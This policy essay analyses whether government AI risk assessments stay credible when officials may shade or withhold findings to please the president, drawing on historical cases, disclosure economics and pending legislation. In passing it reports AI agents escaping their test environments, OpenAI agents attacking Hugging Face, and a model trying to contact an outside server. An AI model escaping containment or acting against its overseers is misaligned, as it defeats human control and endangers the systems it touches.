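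The edits were shading, but reviewers made them and the scientists knew about them. A later survey by the same group found behaviour closer to self-restraint. The group wrote to more than 63,000 federal scientists at 16 agencies in 2018, and about 7% replied. Roughly a fifth of those who answered said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, though they had not been explicitly ordered to. Hundreds of scientists therefore reported the behaviour, but too few replied to show how common it was in the government as a whole.

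### The CDC's weekly report

The *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* is the main scientific journal of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Congressional investigators found that in 2020 political appointees at the health department altered or delayed five of the journal's articles on the coronavirus and tried to control several others. KFF Health News' *Trump Administration’s Halt of CDC’s Weekly Scientific Report Stalls Bird Flu Studies* describes one of these articles, about an outbreak at a summer camp in Georgia.

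Paul Alexander, a scientific adviser at the department, complained to the editors that the article "sends the wrong message" because it read as advice against reopening. The CDC kept the data but removed the remarks on what the outbreak meant for schools. Alexander later cited this and another case in a message to a colleague, writing, "Small victory but a victory nonetheless and yippee!!!"

One can defend the cut on the grounds that reopening schools was a political decision, which scientists can reasonably leave to politicians. But explaining what an outbreak among children at a camp suggests about children in classrooms is mostly science, and it was the part a parent could use. Anyone checking the article's figures would have found no errors, even though that explanation was missing.

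In January 2025, on Trump's first full day back in office, the acting health secretary ordered agencies not to publish anything without a presidential appointee's approval. The CDC's scientific journal missed an issue, and three finished studies of bird flu went unpublished, including one that had tested about 150 cattle veterinarians for signs of past infection. The CDC said it was a short pause so that the new team could set up a review process, which would be normal. But officials told CBS News that appointees kept refusing to release the studies as the pause began to lift (*Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal*).

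Appointees ordered staff to publish research on the health risks of wildfires, days after Trump had criticized California's Democratic governor over the fires there. Staff hurried to find some, and several officials said they complied because they feared for their jobs. There is no report that anyone altered those studies. In 2025 appointees chose which true findings the public would read. Some of what they were withholding came out by accident when a table from the study of infected cats went online, and officials rushed to remove it.

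### When shading is likely

Put together, these cases suggest an argument about AI:

1. Officials can shade a judgment more easily when the evidence is ambiguous.
2. To do it, they have to know which answer the leader wants.
3. They are less likely to be caught when few outsiders can check.
4. AI assessments are ambiguous, politically charged and hard to check.
5. So we should expect officials to shade AI assessments.

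The Iraq estimates fit the first three steps well. Inspectors had left in 1998, so analysts had to guess at Iraq's weapons from its intentions. Everyone knew what the administration wanted, and most critics couldn't see the evidence because it was secret. The camp article kept its numbers, which were firm, but lost the interpretation, which was open to argument.

But these conditions aren't enough on their own. All three held to some degree for the alleged alliance with al-Qaeda, and the analysts still refused to conclude that one existed. They held for Venezuela too. It also seems to matter whether assessors already half believe the convenient answer. A president can appoint people who do, which is a reason to watch closely how assessors are selected.

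The fourth step is where the argument needs the most repair, because "AI assessments" covers two very different things.

#### Test scores

A measured score leaves little room for shading. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, and anyone with enough computing power can download that model and test its hacking skills. An official who changed the figure to 12% would be taking a silly risk. American models are harder to check, since outsiders depend on the developer for access. But the developers run their own tests, and a company that disliked a false score would have every reason to complain. (It would be much slower to complain about a flattering one.)

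An official can slant the description of a score more easily than the score itself. Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. An official could accurately write that it "failed nine times out of ten". She could also point out that an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, in five attempts and about 88% in twenty. Ten attempts are also too few to establish the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. So "rarely succeeds" and "will probably succeed if the attacker is patient" are both defensible descriptions of the same result, and I expect a nervous official to choose the one the president would prefer.

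#### Judgments of overall risk

No benchmark measures how likely people are to lose control of an AI system in the next ten years, or how likely an AI model is to help someone cause an epidemic, so an assessor has to combine test scores with guesses about future models, attackers and defences. If honest experts would give anything from 1% to 30%, an official who privately thinks 20% can write 5% and still be within that range. Prendergast's model of yes-men predicts the most agreement with the boss in this case, because nobody will learn the true number in time to check the estimate.

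Two groups are preparing such judgments. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report on risks and opportunities by about February 2027, and Trump has also asked his advisory council, PCAST, for a report on risks, according to a White House statement in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Appointees lead both groups, and neither group can settle the matter by running a test.

The president's preference is also clearer on some subjects than on others. He has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, so an official who writes about loss of control knows which answer is unwelcome. Officials who write about hacking face less pressure to play down the risk and may even face pressure to exaggerate it, because the June 2026 order treats advanced AI as a security problem and the administration likes to hear about the dangers of Chinese models. A report on a Chinese model that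 was slanted to please the administration would probably exaggerate the risk. Under Biden, officials would have had more reason to exaggerate AI risks of all kinds.

Outside checks are weak here too. Academics and companies can publish rival estimates, and Britain's institute tests many of the same models, but none of them can see the NSA's classified results, which the task force presumably can. Readers may therefore assume that the officials know more, an assumption British ministers relied on in 2002.

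The argument that officials shade their judgments to suit the president is weak for scores, stronger for the words that explain them, and strongest for judgments about dangers the president has already dismissed. It gives reason to expect shading, but it doesn't show that any particular official has done it. The analysts who wrote about Venezuela would also have seemed likely to shade their judgments, and they did not.

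Iraq also suggests that the timing of publication matters. In the winter of 2002, inspectors there were sending the intelligence agencies new evidence, but the agencies did not revise their published estimate. Once the task force has published a judgment on AI risk with the president's approval, a tester who gets an alarming result the following month will have to contradict it.

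## What a government risk assessment is worth to an outside reader

When the security manager of a water company reads the task force's report in February, she won't see the drafts. She will know roughly who wrote it, who could dismiss them and what the president had already said about AI, and she will have to use that to decide how much the report should change her mind.

The *credibility* of an assessment is how much it should change the views of a reader who knows its authors' incentives. An accurate assessment can lack credibility. If a testing center would call every model safe whatever it found, its verdict on a safe model is accurate, but a reader who knows this learns nothing from it. Credibility also differs from public trust, which is how much people believe a report, whether or not they should.

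### A thousand models

Suppose a center tests 1,000 AI models, of which 200 are dangerous. Its tests raise an alarm for 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. That makes 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones. The tests miss 20 dangerous models and pass 720 safe ones.

The center publishes only its alarms, so for any given model the manager sees either an alarm or nothing. Before she looks, she should put the chance of danger at 20%. If the center publishes every alarm and she sees none, her model is one of 740, of which 20 are dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

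P(dangerous | no alarm) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 3%

If she does see an alarm, her model is one of 260, of which 180 are dangerous, or about 69%.

Now suppose the president dislikes alarms and officials withhold 70% of them, the correct and the false alike. That removes 126 correct alarms and 56 false ones. The models without a published alarm now include 146 dangerous ones (the 20 that the tests missed and the 126 that officials kept quiet about) and 776 safe ones:

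P(dangerous | no alarm) = 146 / (146 + 776) ≈ 16%

When officials published no alarm, the reader used to cut her estimate from 20% to 3%. Now she barely cuts it, although the testing is as good as before. Officials publish 54 correct alarms and 24 false ones, so 69% of published alarms are still correct.

Under a president who welcomes alarms, alarms become less reliable. Suppose officials publish every real alarm and also turn 70% of the passes into alarms. They add 14 alarms about dangerous models and 504 about safe ones. Only 194 of the 778 published alarms are then about dangerous models.

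| What officials do | Danger if there is no alarm | Danger if there is an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every alarm | 3% | 69% |
| Withhold 70% of alarms | 16% | 69% |
| Turn 70% of passes into alarms | 3% | 25% |

In both cases, the leader's preference makes the findings he wants less credible and leaves unwelcome findings as credible as before. Added false alarms quickly make a warning less reliable because most models in the example are safe. If officials change only 10% of passes to warnings, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous falls from 69% to about 54%.

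The 70% rate is invented, which is the weak point of this analysis. Nobody outside the government knows the real rate, and a reader who wrongly assumes it is zero will underestimate a model's danger by a factor of about six. But she doesn't need an exact figure to see that silence doesn't prove a model is safe. For any rate between 30% and 90%, a model has a 9% to 19% chance of being dangerous even when she sees no alarm.

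### Why silence is not always bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument that withholding shouldn't work. They were writing mainly about sellers who know the quality of their goods, but it carries over to a center that grades models from A (safest) to E and wants all of them to look safe:

1. The center publishes its A grades, since it gains by doing so.
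2. Readers then know that a model without a published grade got a B or worse, and treat it as an average of B to E.
3. A model with a B is better than that average, so the center publishes the B grades too.
4. The same reasoning brings out the C and D grades.
5. Only E grades are left, and readers treat silence as an E.

The thousand models give the same result. If the center publishes its passes and withholds its alarms, and the manager knows that it tested her model, then a missing report must mean the test raised an alarm. She should put the chance that the model is dangerous at 69%, as she would if she had read the report.

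The argument fails when readers don't know that a finding exists, as the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose the center tests only one model in ten, never announces which, publishes the passes and withholds every alarm. The manager's model has no report. It may have failed, but it's much more likely that nobody tested it, so her estimate rises only from 20% to about 21%. Officials can therefore hide a bad result among the models they never tested. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and the public doesn't know which model most of them tested.

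AI developers have also been able to stay silent about problems without outsiders noticing. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, several developers, including OpenAI, admitted that other agents had escaped too. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these admissions often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found the escapes. Until then, hardly anyone knew that the escapes had gone unreported.

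A missing report is also no evidence of danger if officials may publish neither good nor bad results about American models, as the reported instruction of June 2026 seemed to require. In that case, the manager's estimate stays at 20%. Critics who assume that every unpublished evaluation hides a scandal ignore this fair point in the officials' favour. But the same rule also stops an honest tester from publicly clearing a safe model.

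A bank that reports an attack may also face lawsuits, so its silence might only mean that it wants to avoid being sued. Constantin reported that in November the task force discussed how to let banks, energy firms and emergency services disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

Grossman and Milgrom's theory also depends on readers inferring bad news from silence. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, published in 2021, people with bad information often withheld it, and the people receiving the information weren't suspicious enough when they did. If that holds for government reports, withholding bad news misleads the public more than the theory predicts.

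### Why advice gets vaguer

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that whoever publishes a finding can prove it. But much of a risk assessment is judgment, which an official can't prove to a reader. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyzes what happens when the recipient of advice can't check it.

In an AI version of their model, an official knows how dangerous a system is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand. A reader wants to set precautions at the level of the danger, but the official wants them 10 points lower because the president dislikes burdens on industry. If the danger is 60 and the reader will believe her, she says "50" to get the precautions she wants. If he expects that and adds 10 back, she says "40", and the same adjustments continue, so he can't rely on any exact number she gives.

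He can still believe a vague statement. Suppose she says only whether the danger is above or below 70. He sets precautions at the middle of the range she names, which is 85 if she says "above" and 35 if she says "below". When the danger is exactly 70, she wants precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either, so she doesn't care which she says. When the danger is higher she prefers 85, and when it is lower she prefers 35, so she has no reason to lie.

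The closer their interests, the more she can tell him. With a gap of 5 points, she can report one of three levels, divided at about 53 and 87. With a gap of 25 points or more, he can learn nothing from what she says, even if she knows the exact answer.

The levels also cover unequal ranges. In the version with a 10-point gap, "low" covers 0 to 70 and "high" only 70 to 100, so a reader learns more from "high", the word the official would rather not use.

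I would be careful about inferring from a vague report that the assessor's aims differ from the reader's. A report may be vague because the evidence is thin, the details are classified, or a committee couldn't agree on the wording. But the model does explain why an assessor might give a figure to a colleague who shares her aims and tell the public only that the risk is "moderate".

### Statements against interest

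American courts usually exclude secondhand statements, but they have long admitted some by an absent witness if the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it true. In a risk assessment, a *statement against interest* is a finding that harms the interests of the officials who made it.

Such a finding may deserve more weight than the table suggests. The example assumed that officials withhold correct and false alarms at the same rate, but an official will probably check her work before publishing a finding the president won't like, so more of the false alarms will be withheld. If officials withhold 60% of the correct alarms and 90% of the false ones, they publish 72 correct alarms and 8 false ones, so 90% of published alarms are correct.

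It is hard to know what the authors' interests are. CAISI's alarming results about DeepSeek did not go against its interests, since the commerce secretary was delighted with them. The results may be sound, but a reader has to believe them because of the tests, not because of any courage it took to publish them. Under Biden, writing that a much-feared danger was small would have taken some courage, so readers should have given such a finding extra weight.

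### A company, a legislature and an ally

#### A company

The water company can spend $1 million on defences that would prevent a $10 million loss if the model its attackers use is dangerous. This is worth the money on average if the chance of danger is above 10%. If the center publishes every alarm, the chance of danger when it publishes none is 3%, and the company can keep its money. If officials withhold 70% of alarms, that chance is 16%, and the defences are worth buying. The model is safe in 776 of those 922 cases without a published alarm, so withholding costs businesses money even when there was no danger to hide. A manager who doesn't know about the withholding won't buy the defences, which leaves the company exposed to the 16% risk.

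A company considering a Chinese model can get more evidence, because it can rerun the government's tests or pay someone to do so. It should still take into account that the administration wants bad news about Chinese AI. Budd wrote in his June letter to the White House that open findings also benefit researchers and benchmarking groups outside government.

Developers have their own reason to want a credible government tester, because buyers will more readily believe a government that says a model is safe than the company selling it. Companies whose models test well benefit most from this. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, ABC News reported.

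Other assessors may soon be available. On December 3, 2026, the task force's leaders and AI executives set deadlines for four goals of their nonbinding accord, according to a Semafor report excerpted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadline for hiring external safety auditors was the end of that month. An auditor doesn't depend on the president the way a federal tester does. But if the developer pays the auditor, the manager will have to work through the same table again with the developer in the president's place.

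#### A legislature

Congress can ask whether a finding exists, which the water company can't do. Even a bare list of the models CAISI has tested would make much of Grossman and Milgrom's argument apply again, because members could see which reports were missing. They can also read classified results in private, but they can't easily tell whether an assessor shaded a judgment before it reached them.

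So far, members of Congress seem to be making do with evidence from outside the federal government. In a November 17 letter posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators urged the task force to start a national effort against AI-enabled cyberattacks. They gave four reasons, none of them a federal evaluation of an AI model: serious flaws that AI had found in PHP, software behind millions of websites; unauthorized AI agents getting into bank customers' accounts; a wave of attacks in Japan; and a test in which the company Cohere saw a Chinese Qwen model try to connect to a server in China. They cited CNN for the scale of the PHP flaws and Cohere for the test.

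The senators handled Cohere's result well. They wrote that it "does not establish deliberate malicious behavior", which is more restrained than one might expect about a Chinese model in a letter asking for action.

That doesn't mean they distrust the government's testers. A CAISI evaluation might have been out of date or irrelevant, and the letter asked for NIST's help with standards. But a legislature that can't cite its own government's tests has to rely on what companies choose to disclose.

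#### An allied government

Allies are probably the outside readers best placed to judge an American assessment. Britain's better-funded institute has already tested a Chinese model together with the American center. When British officials read an American assessment of a model they have also tested, they can compare it with their own results and learn which way the Americans tend to lean.

But allied governments' interests differ from Washington's. Trump wants American AI to lead the world, and an ally is a potential customer for it. Based on Crawford and Sobel's model, one would expect Washington to warn sharply about Chinese systems and use vaguer language about American ones. An ally that wants to keep receiving American findings has good reason to keep its doubts about them private, so a lack of public complaints from London or Tokyo is weak evidence that they trust those findings.

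In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. These figures don't measure the credibility of government risk assessments, because someone can despise American AI policy and still believe an American test score.

### The AI risk report from the president's advisers

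Readers should soon be able to apply these tests to a real report. At its first official meeting, on October 15, 2026, the Super Intelligence Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST, the president's council of outside advisers. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three areas the council is to evaluate: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability".

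The last of these, control, is surprising because Trump's June order covered only cyber capabilities, and a month before the meeting he had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. If officials were avoiding every subject that might annoy him, they would have left control off the list. Perhaps they understood the phrase mainly as a question of who is liable when an AI agent misbehaves, which would be much less likely to annoy him.

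The task force adopted its charter at the same meeting, which started its 120 days, so they end on February 12, 2027. The council needs to finish before then if the task force is to use its work. There was no sign of the report by December 4. According to a White House account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

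#### Who is writing it

Trump named the council's first 13 members in March. According to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026), they include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, Michael Dell, and the investor Marc Andreessen. These eight build AI models, sell the computers that run them, or invest in companies that do. Two others run nuclear and fusion companies that hope to sell power.

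John Martinis, a physicist, is the only university scientist among the 13 members. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) points out that eight of the 15 people who served in Trump's first term were university scientists and only two were chief executives. None of the current 13 is best known for work on biosecurity, although biosecurity makes up a third of the assignment. The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House said it would appoint more.

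A president is entitled to select advisers, and the selection may even make their assessments more accurate. Zuckerberg and Brin can find out things about frontier models that no professor could, while a council of academics might write an independent report that covers only last year's systems. But the selection also makes a reassuring conclusion less credible, because a reader could easily attribute it to the choice of advisers rather than to the risks being small.

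The co-chairs make this worse. David Sacks talked Trump out of signing the May order. When the council's members were announced, he wrote that it would make recommendations "to ensure that America leads—and wins" in AI, Taylor reported. Michael Kratsios, the other co-chair, also helps manage CAISSI, if the report that Reuters relayed is right.

Kratsios's two roles matter to readers who want to check one assessment against another. In the example, an alarm raises the estimated probability of danger from 20% to 69%, and a second alarm from an independent tester would raise it to about 95%. If the second tester only repeats the first, the probability stays at 69%. The same applies to reassurance. If CAISI and the council both conclude that American models are under control, their agreement shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

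The council also depends on Trump for its existence. His order of January 2025 (govinfo) would have ended it after two years, about three weeks before the task force's deadline, unless he extended it. He continued it in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Its members serve without pay, but their companies have a great deal to lose from a hostile administration.

#### What would be against interest

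Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that developers can't reliably control their most advanced models. She expects this council to call the risk manageable 95% of the time when it is manageable and 80% of the time when it isn't. A reassuring report lowers her estimate only to about 17%, but a warning raises it to 50%. These numbers are guesses, and a reader who trusts the council more would use different ones, but with most reasonable guesses a warning will change her estimate more than a reassurance will.

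Warnings about Chinese models, hackers or the need for more American computing power would not qualify, because the administration and the members' companies can discuss those subjects comfortably. Even criticism of an American company might be convenient. Trump left Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk off the council (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*), so a chapter on OpenAI's escaped agent would be about a competitor of Meta and Google.

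A call for compulsory testing is harder to interpret than it looks. Trump and Sacks would strongly oppose it, but large companies can sometimes tolerate expensive rules that keep smaller rivals out. Readers can also learn less from a proposal like this than from a finding.

An outside reader would probably be most convinced by a plain finding about control, for example that several American developers, including members' own companies, had models escape their test environments this year and cannot yet prevent it. That finding would contradict the president and embarrass the committee. An admission that a named Meta or Google model gives a beginner real help with a biological weapon would be nearly as convincing. So would a signed dissent, because it would show readers a disagreement that a committee normally settles in private.

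Outside readers could still place some belief in a reassuring report, but only if it gave evidence they could check. The National Academies, the private scientific body, offer a comparison for two of the three subjects. Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, lists a 2025 report on the benefits and risks of AI in biotechnology and a more recent expert consultation on cybersecurity. If the council finds less danger than the Academies did and explains why, that is an ordinary scientific disagreement, but if it gives no reasons, the most likely explanation is its membership.

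The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the task force would also reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The people writing the council's report will decide whether to include any evidence these groups provide.

Readers will also learn from how the council approves its text. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that Biden's council considered a report on AI in a livestreamed meeting in April 2024. Two of that council's three co-chairs were university scientists, and the report was about using AI to speed up research, a subject few people mind discussing in public. A livestream of Zuckerberg, Huang and Sacks discussing a draft on whether companies can control their models would be much more informative.

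## Can assessors be protected from the leaders they report to?

A reader who suspects that officials hold back bad news can give less weight to the good news they publish. Congress could instead change the rules so that officials have less reason or less freedom to hold anything back. Reformers usually propose some mix of seven protections. A president's preferences reach officials' work in four ways, and the table shows which of these each protection would block, assuming that leaders obey the law.

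| Protection | Direction | Clearance | Selection | Self-restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute fixing the center's mandate | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Duty to publish on a set date | Yes | Yes | No | Withholding only |
| Fixed term for the head | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Scientific integrity rules | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Dissent channel | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
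| Direct reports to Congress | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Several independent assessors | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

A president's choice of assessors is the hardest kind of influence to block, and blocking other kinds of influence may encourage it, because a president who can't edit a report has more reason to choose carefully who writes it.

### What each protection does

If Congress wrote the center's tasks into law, a commerce secretary couldn't lawfully order it to stop evaluating American models, and a tester nervous about proposing such a study could cite the statute. But a duty to test wouldn't require the center to publish, so the secretary could still leave the results in review for a year. The secretary could also appoint a director who thinks the tests are worthless.

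A duty to publish on a set date is stronger. In climate science, such a duty got two unwelcome reports published but didn't protect the scientists writing a third. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires the government to send Congress a climate assessment at least every four years. President George W. Bush's administration missed its deadline in 2004. Environmental groups sued, a federal judge ordered the administration in August 2007 to produce the assessment by the end of May 2008, and officials released it that month. In 2018 the first Trump administration published a grim assessment on the day after Thanksgiving, when few people read the news. Trump said of its economic forecasts, "I don't believe it." In April 2025 his second administration dismissed the scientists who were writing the next assessment.

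In the earlier decision rule, a deadline works by penalizing silence. If missing a statutory date would hurt an official as much as a bad reception would, her threshold for speaking falls to zero. But she could still publish on time and write 30% where she believes 60%.

A fixed term helps protect officials who report unwelcome findings, but only if the president can't fire them before it ends. The commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term "unless sooner removed", and Trump removed Erika McEntarfer about a year and a half into hers.

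Scientific integrity rules forbid officials to alter or suppress findings for political reasons. In September 2019 Trump said that Hurricane Dorian would hit Alabama. Government forecasters in Birmingham told the public that it wouldn't, and their parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, issued an unsigned statement criticizing them. An outside panel later found that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had broken its integrity policy, but nobody was punished. Jacobs kept his job, and in 2025 Trump put him in charge of the agency again. Since May 2025, under a Trump order on "gold standard science", a political appointee in each agency has been responsible for handling alleged violations.

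A dissent channel helps most when the appointee in charge sincerely agrees with the president, because a subordinate can use it to report her finding without going through the appointee. American diplomats have had one since 1971, with a ban on reprisals. When about a thousand of them used it in January 2017 to oppose Trump's travel ban, his press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go". That gave diplomats reason to doubt that the ban on reprisals would protect them. The public also doesn't normally see what goes through such a channel.

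Reports that the law sends straight to Congress avoid clearance, but this matters only if the testers write the reports themselves.

Having several assessors is the only protection on the list that deals well with selection, because no president can choose all of them. It makes dishonesty easier to catch, though it doesn't make any one assessor more honest.

### How the jobs figures come out

The US statistical agencies combine several of these protections, and they usually work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announces the dates of its monthly jobs reports well in advance. Career staff collect and calculate the figures, and the commissioner sees them only when they are final, a couple of days before release. The chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers receives them the afternoon before release and may tell the president. Other officials may not comment publicly until some time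 after the release. Under OMB's directives, the bureau writes its own press release, which must describe the data without policy commentary.

Each step prevents a particular kind of interference. Because the release date is public, nobody can suppress an unfavorable report without being noticed. Political appointees see the numbers too late to bargain over them, and the ban on early comment stops them from telling the public how to interpret the data before it is released.

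Some of this grew out of a dispute in 1971, when Harold Goldstein, a senior BLS official, gave reporters a cautious interpretation of unemployment figures that the labor secretary had welcomed. The Nixon administration ended the bureau's press briefings. Congress's Joint Economic Committee responded by calling the bureau to testify about the figures every month, which gave BLS staff another public forum to explain them.

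The system has come under strain in ways that would also matter for AI testing. On June 1, 2018, about an hour before a strong jobs report, Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to the numbers, and traders inferred that they would be good. After firing McEntarfer, he nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist who had suggested suspending the monthly report, but withdrew the nomination when senators showed little enthusiasm. The Senate's power to reject a nominee seems to have limited whom he could appoint in that case. The bureau never published an unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown had stopped its staff from doing the survey.

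In September 2025 the Department of Agriculture said it would end its yearly report on how many American households struggle to afford food, calling it redundant and politicized. A release calendar didn't prevent this. But the department had to announce and defend the decision, whereas nobody had to explain why NIST's report on the Arlington exercise never appeared.

AI models aren't released monthly, so a testing center would need a different kind of deadline. Congress could require it to publish a model's main scores within, say, 60 days of the model's public release. The center would also have to list every model it had tested, or officials could avoid the deadline by pretending a test never took place.

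### Evidence from budget forecasts

Climate assessments and jobs figures are individual cases, but budget forecasts can be compared across countries. Budget forecasts also resemble risk assessments, because governments care what they conclude and nobody can check the conclusions at the time.

In a 2011 study of official forecasts from 33 countries, the economist Jeffrey Frankel found that governments overestimated their budget balances by an average of about 0.2% of national income one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Chile's forecasts didn't have this bias. Its government has panels of outside experts estimate the long-run price of copper and the economy's trend, the two numbers an optimistic finance minister would most want to adjust.

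This is the best evidence that insulation changes what governments publish, but it doesn't come from an experiment. A government willing to hand those numbers to outsiders may have been more honest to begin with. The American comparison between OMB's optimistic forecasts and the Congressional Budget Office's more accurate ones has a similar problem, because OMB reports to the president and the Congressional Budget Office to Congress, and they also follow different rules. No country has insulated its AI testers for long enough to show what effect it has.

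### What the Supreme Court left standing

For ninety years, Congress could protect the head of an agency by letting the president remove that person only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court took most of that option away on June 29, 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress couldn't protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) this way. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed such protection. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises it must answer to him through the threat of removal.

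The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, it left in place an order keeping Governor Lisa Cook in her job while her case continues, according to Ballotpedia. Congress can't easily extend that exception to an AI center, because the Court based it on the central bank's "distinct historical tradition".

But a testing center is not much like the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the majority's definition, under which an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". The FTC writes binding rules and sues companies, whereas CAISI tests models that companies lend it. The Court also didn't decide what protection Congress may give "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a cabinet secretary.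 A director chosen by the commerce secretary would probably be one, if she counted as an officer at all. Earlier decisions allowed some protection for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role.

A director who only assesses models therefore has a better chance of keeping legal protection than one who can block them. Congress may have to choose between a powerful assessor the president can fire and a weak one he can't. Even the weak assessor's protection is uncertain, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling could also affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants, who do most of the testing.

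Congress can also require Senate confirmation, as it does for the labor statistics commissioner, and set procedures that an agency must follow before it acts. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a supermajority vote on a commission, which would give members of the minority party a veto but could paralyze the commission. For a testing body, Congress could instead require a supermajority to withhold results, so that a deadlock would lead to publication.

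### The bills in Congress

CAISI still has no law of its own. The bill that would most directly provide one is H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved 29–0 on June 25, 2026. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later step. The bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name, and restore its old abbreviation, CAISI.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text before the committee, contains a few real protections. The director would have to evaluate systems from the United States as well as from foreign adversaries, so studying only Chinese models would no longer be a safe choice. She would have the right to join any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That would replace the recent informal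 reporting to the White House with a channel that leaves records.

The bill is weak on publication. The director "may" release an evaluation if she thinks it appropriate, under a heading that reads "Optional publication". The decision would at least be hers rather than the national cyber director's. But the commerce secretary would appoint her, she would have no fixed term or protection from removal, and the secretary, not the director, would write the yearly report to Congress. She would also need a company's consent to publish information it had given her. A score from the center's own test may not count as such information, though a developer with a bad score would surely argue that it does. In the terms used here, the bill would limit direction about what to study but do little about the other three.

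The whole arrangement would expire after five years, so the center would need a friendly Congress and president again fairly soon.

The committee's meeting focused mainly on money. The bill authorizes $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In February, a bipartisan group of senators led by Todd Young and Maria Cantwell had already reintroduced its own bill to authorize the center, according to the Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). A version of that bill passed committee in 2024, MeriTalk reported, but went no further.

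Other bills would create a regulator as well as a tester. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Its original text never mentioned CAISI and gave nearly all the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill created this post in a single line, with no Senate confirmation and no money. The secretary would appoint the official, who would have a lot of power but little protection, and so a strong reason to guess what the secretary wanted.

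*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on frontier AI as of early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would put a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The other two bills rely on independent verification organizations. Developers could not take away the testers' access under SAFE, but the power to block a release would belong to the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at will.

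None of these bills is close to becoming law. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Only SAFE has a sponsor from each party. If H.R. 9363 or any other bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

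### Britain's richer institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the natural comparison for CAISI, its American counterpart. CAISI's supporters often mention the British institute's budget, which is roughly $80 million a year based on the ratio reported by ABC News. H.R. 9363 would narrow the gap to about four to one, and Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have given CAISI the larger budget.

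Both bodies have almost no legal standing. The British institute is part of a government department, no act of Parliament protects it, and a minister renamed it with a press release. It depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. If Congress passed H.R. 9363, the American center would have a firmer legal basis than the British institute but a smaller budget.

So law can't explain why the British institute has been more stable. Money helps, because it pays for a large staff that can keep working when the director changes. British civil servants also normally stay when governments change, and ministers appoint far fewer senior officials. Perhaps most important, British ministers have shown less interest in the test results. No prime minister has called the danger of losing control of AI a hoax, so nobody knows how the institute would cope if one did.

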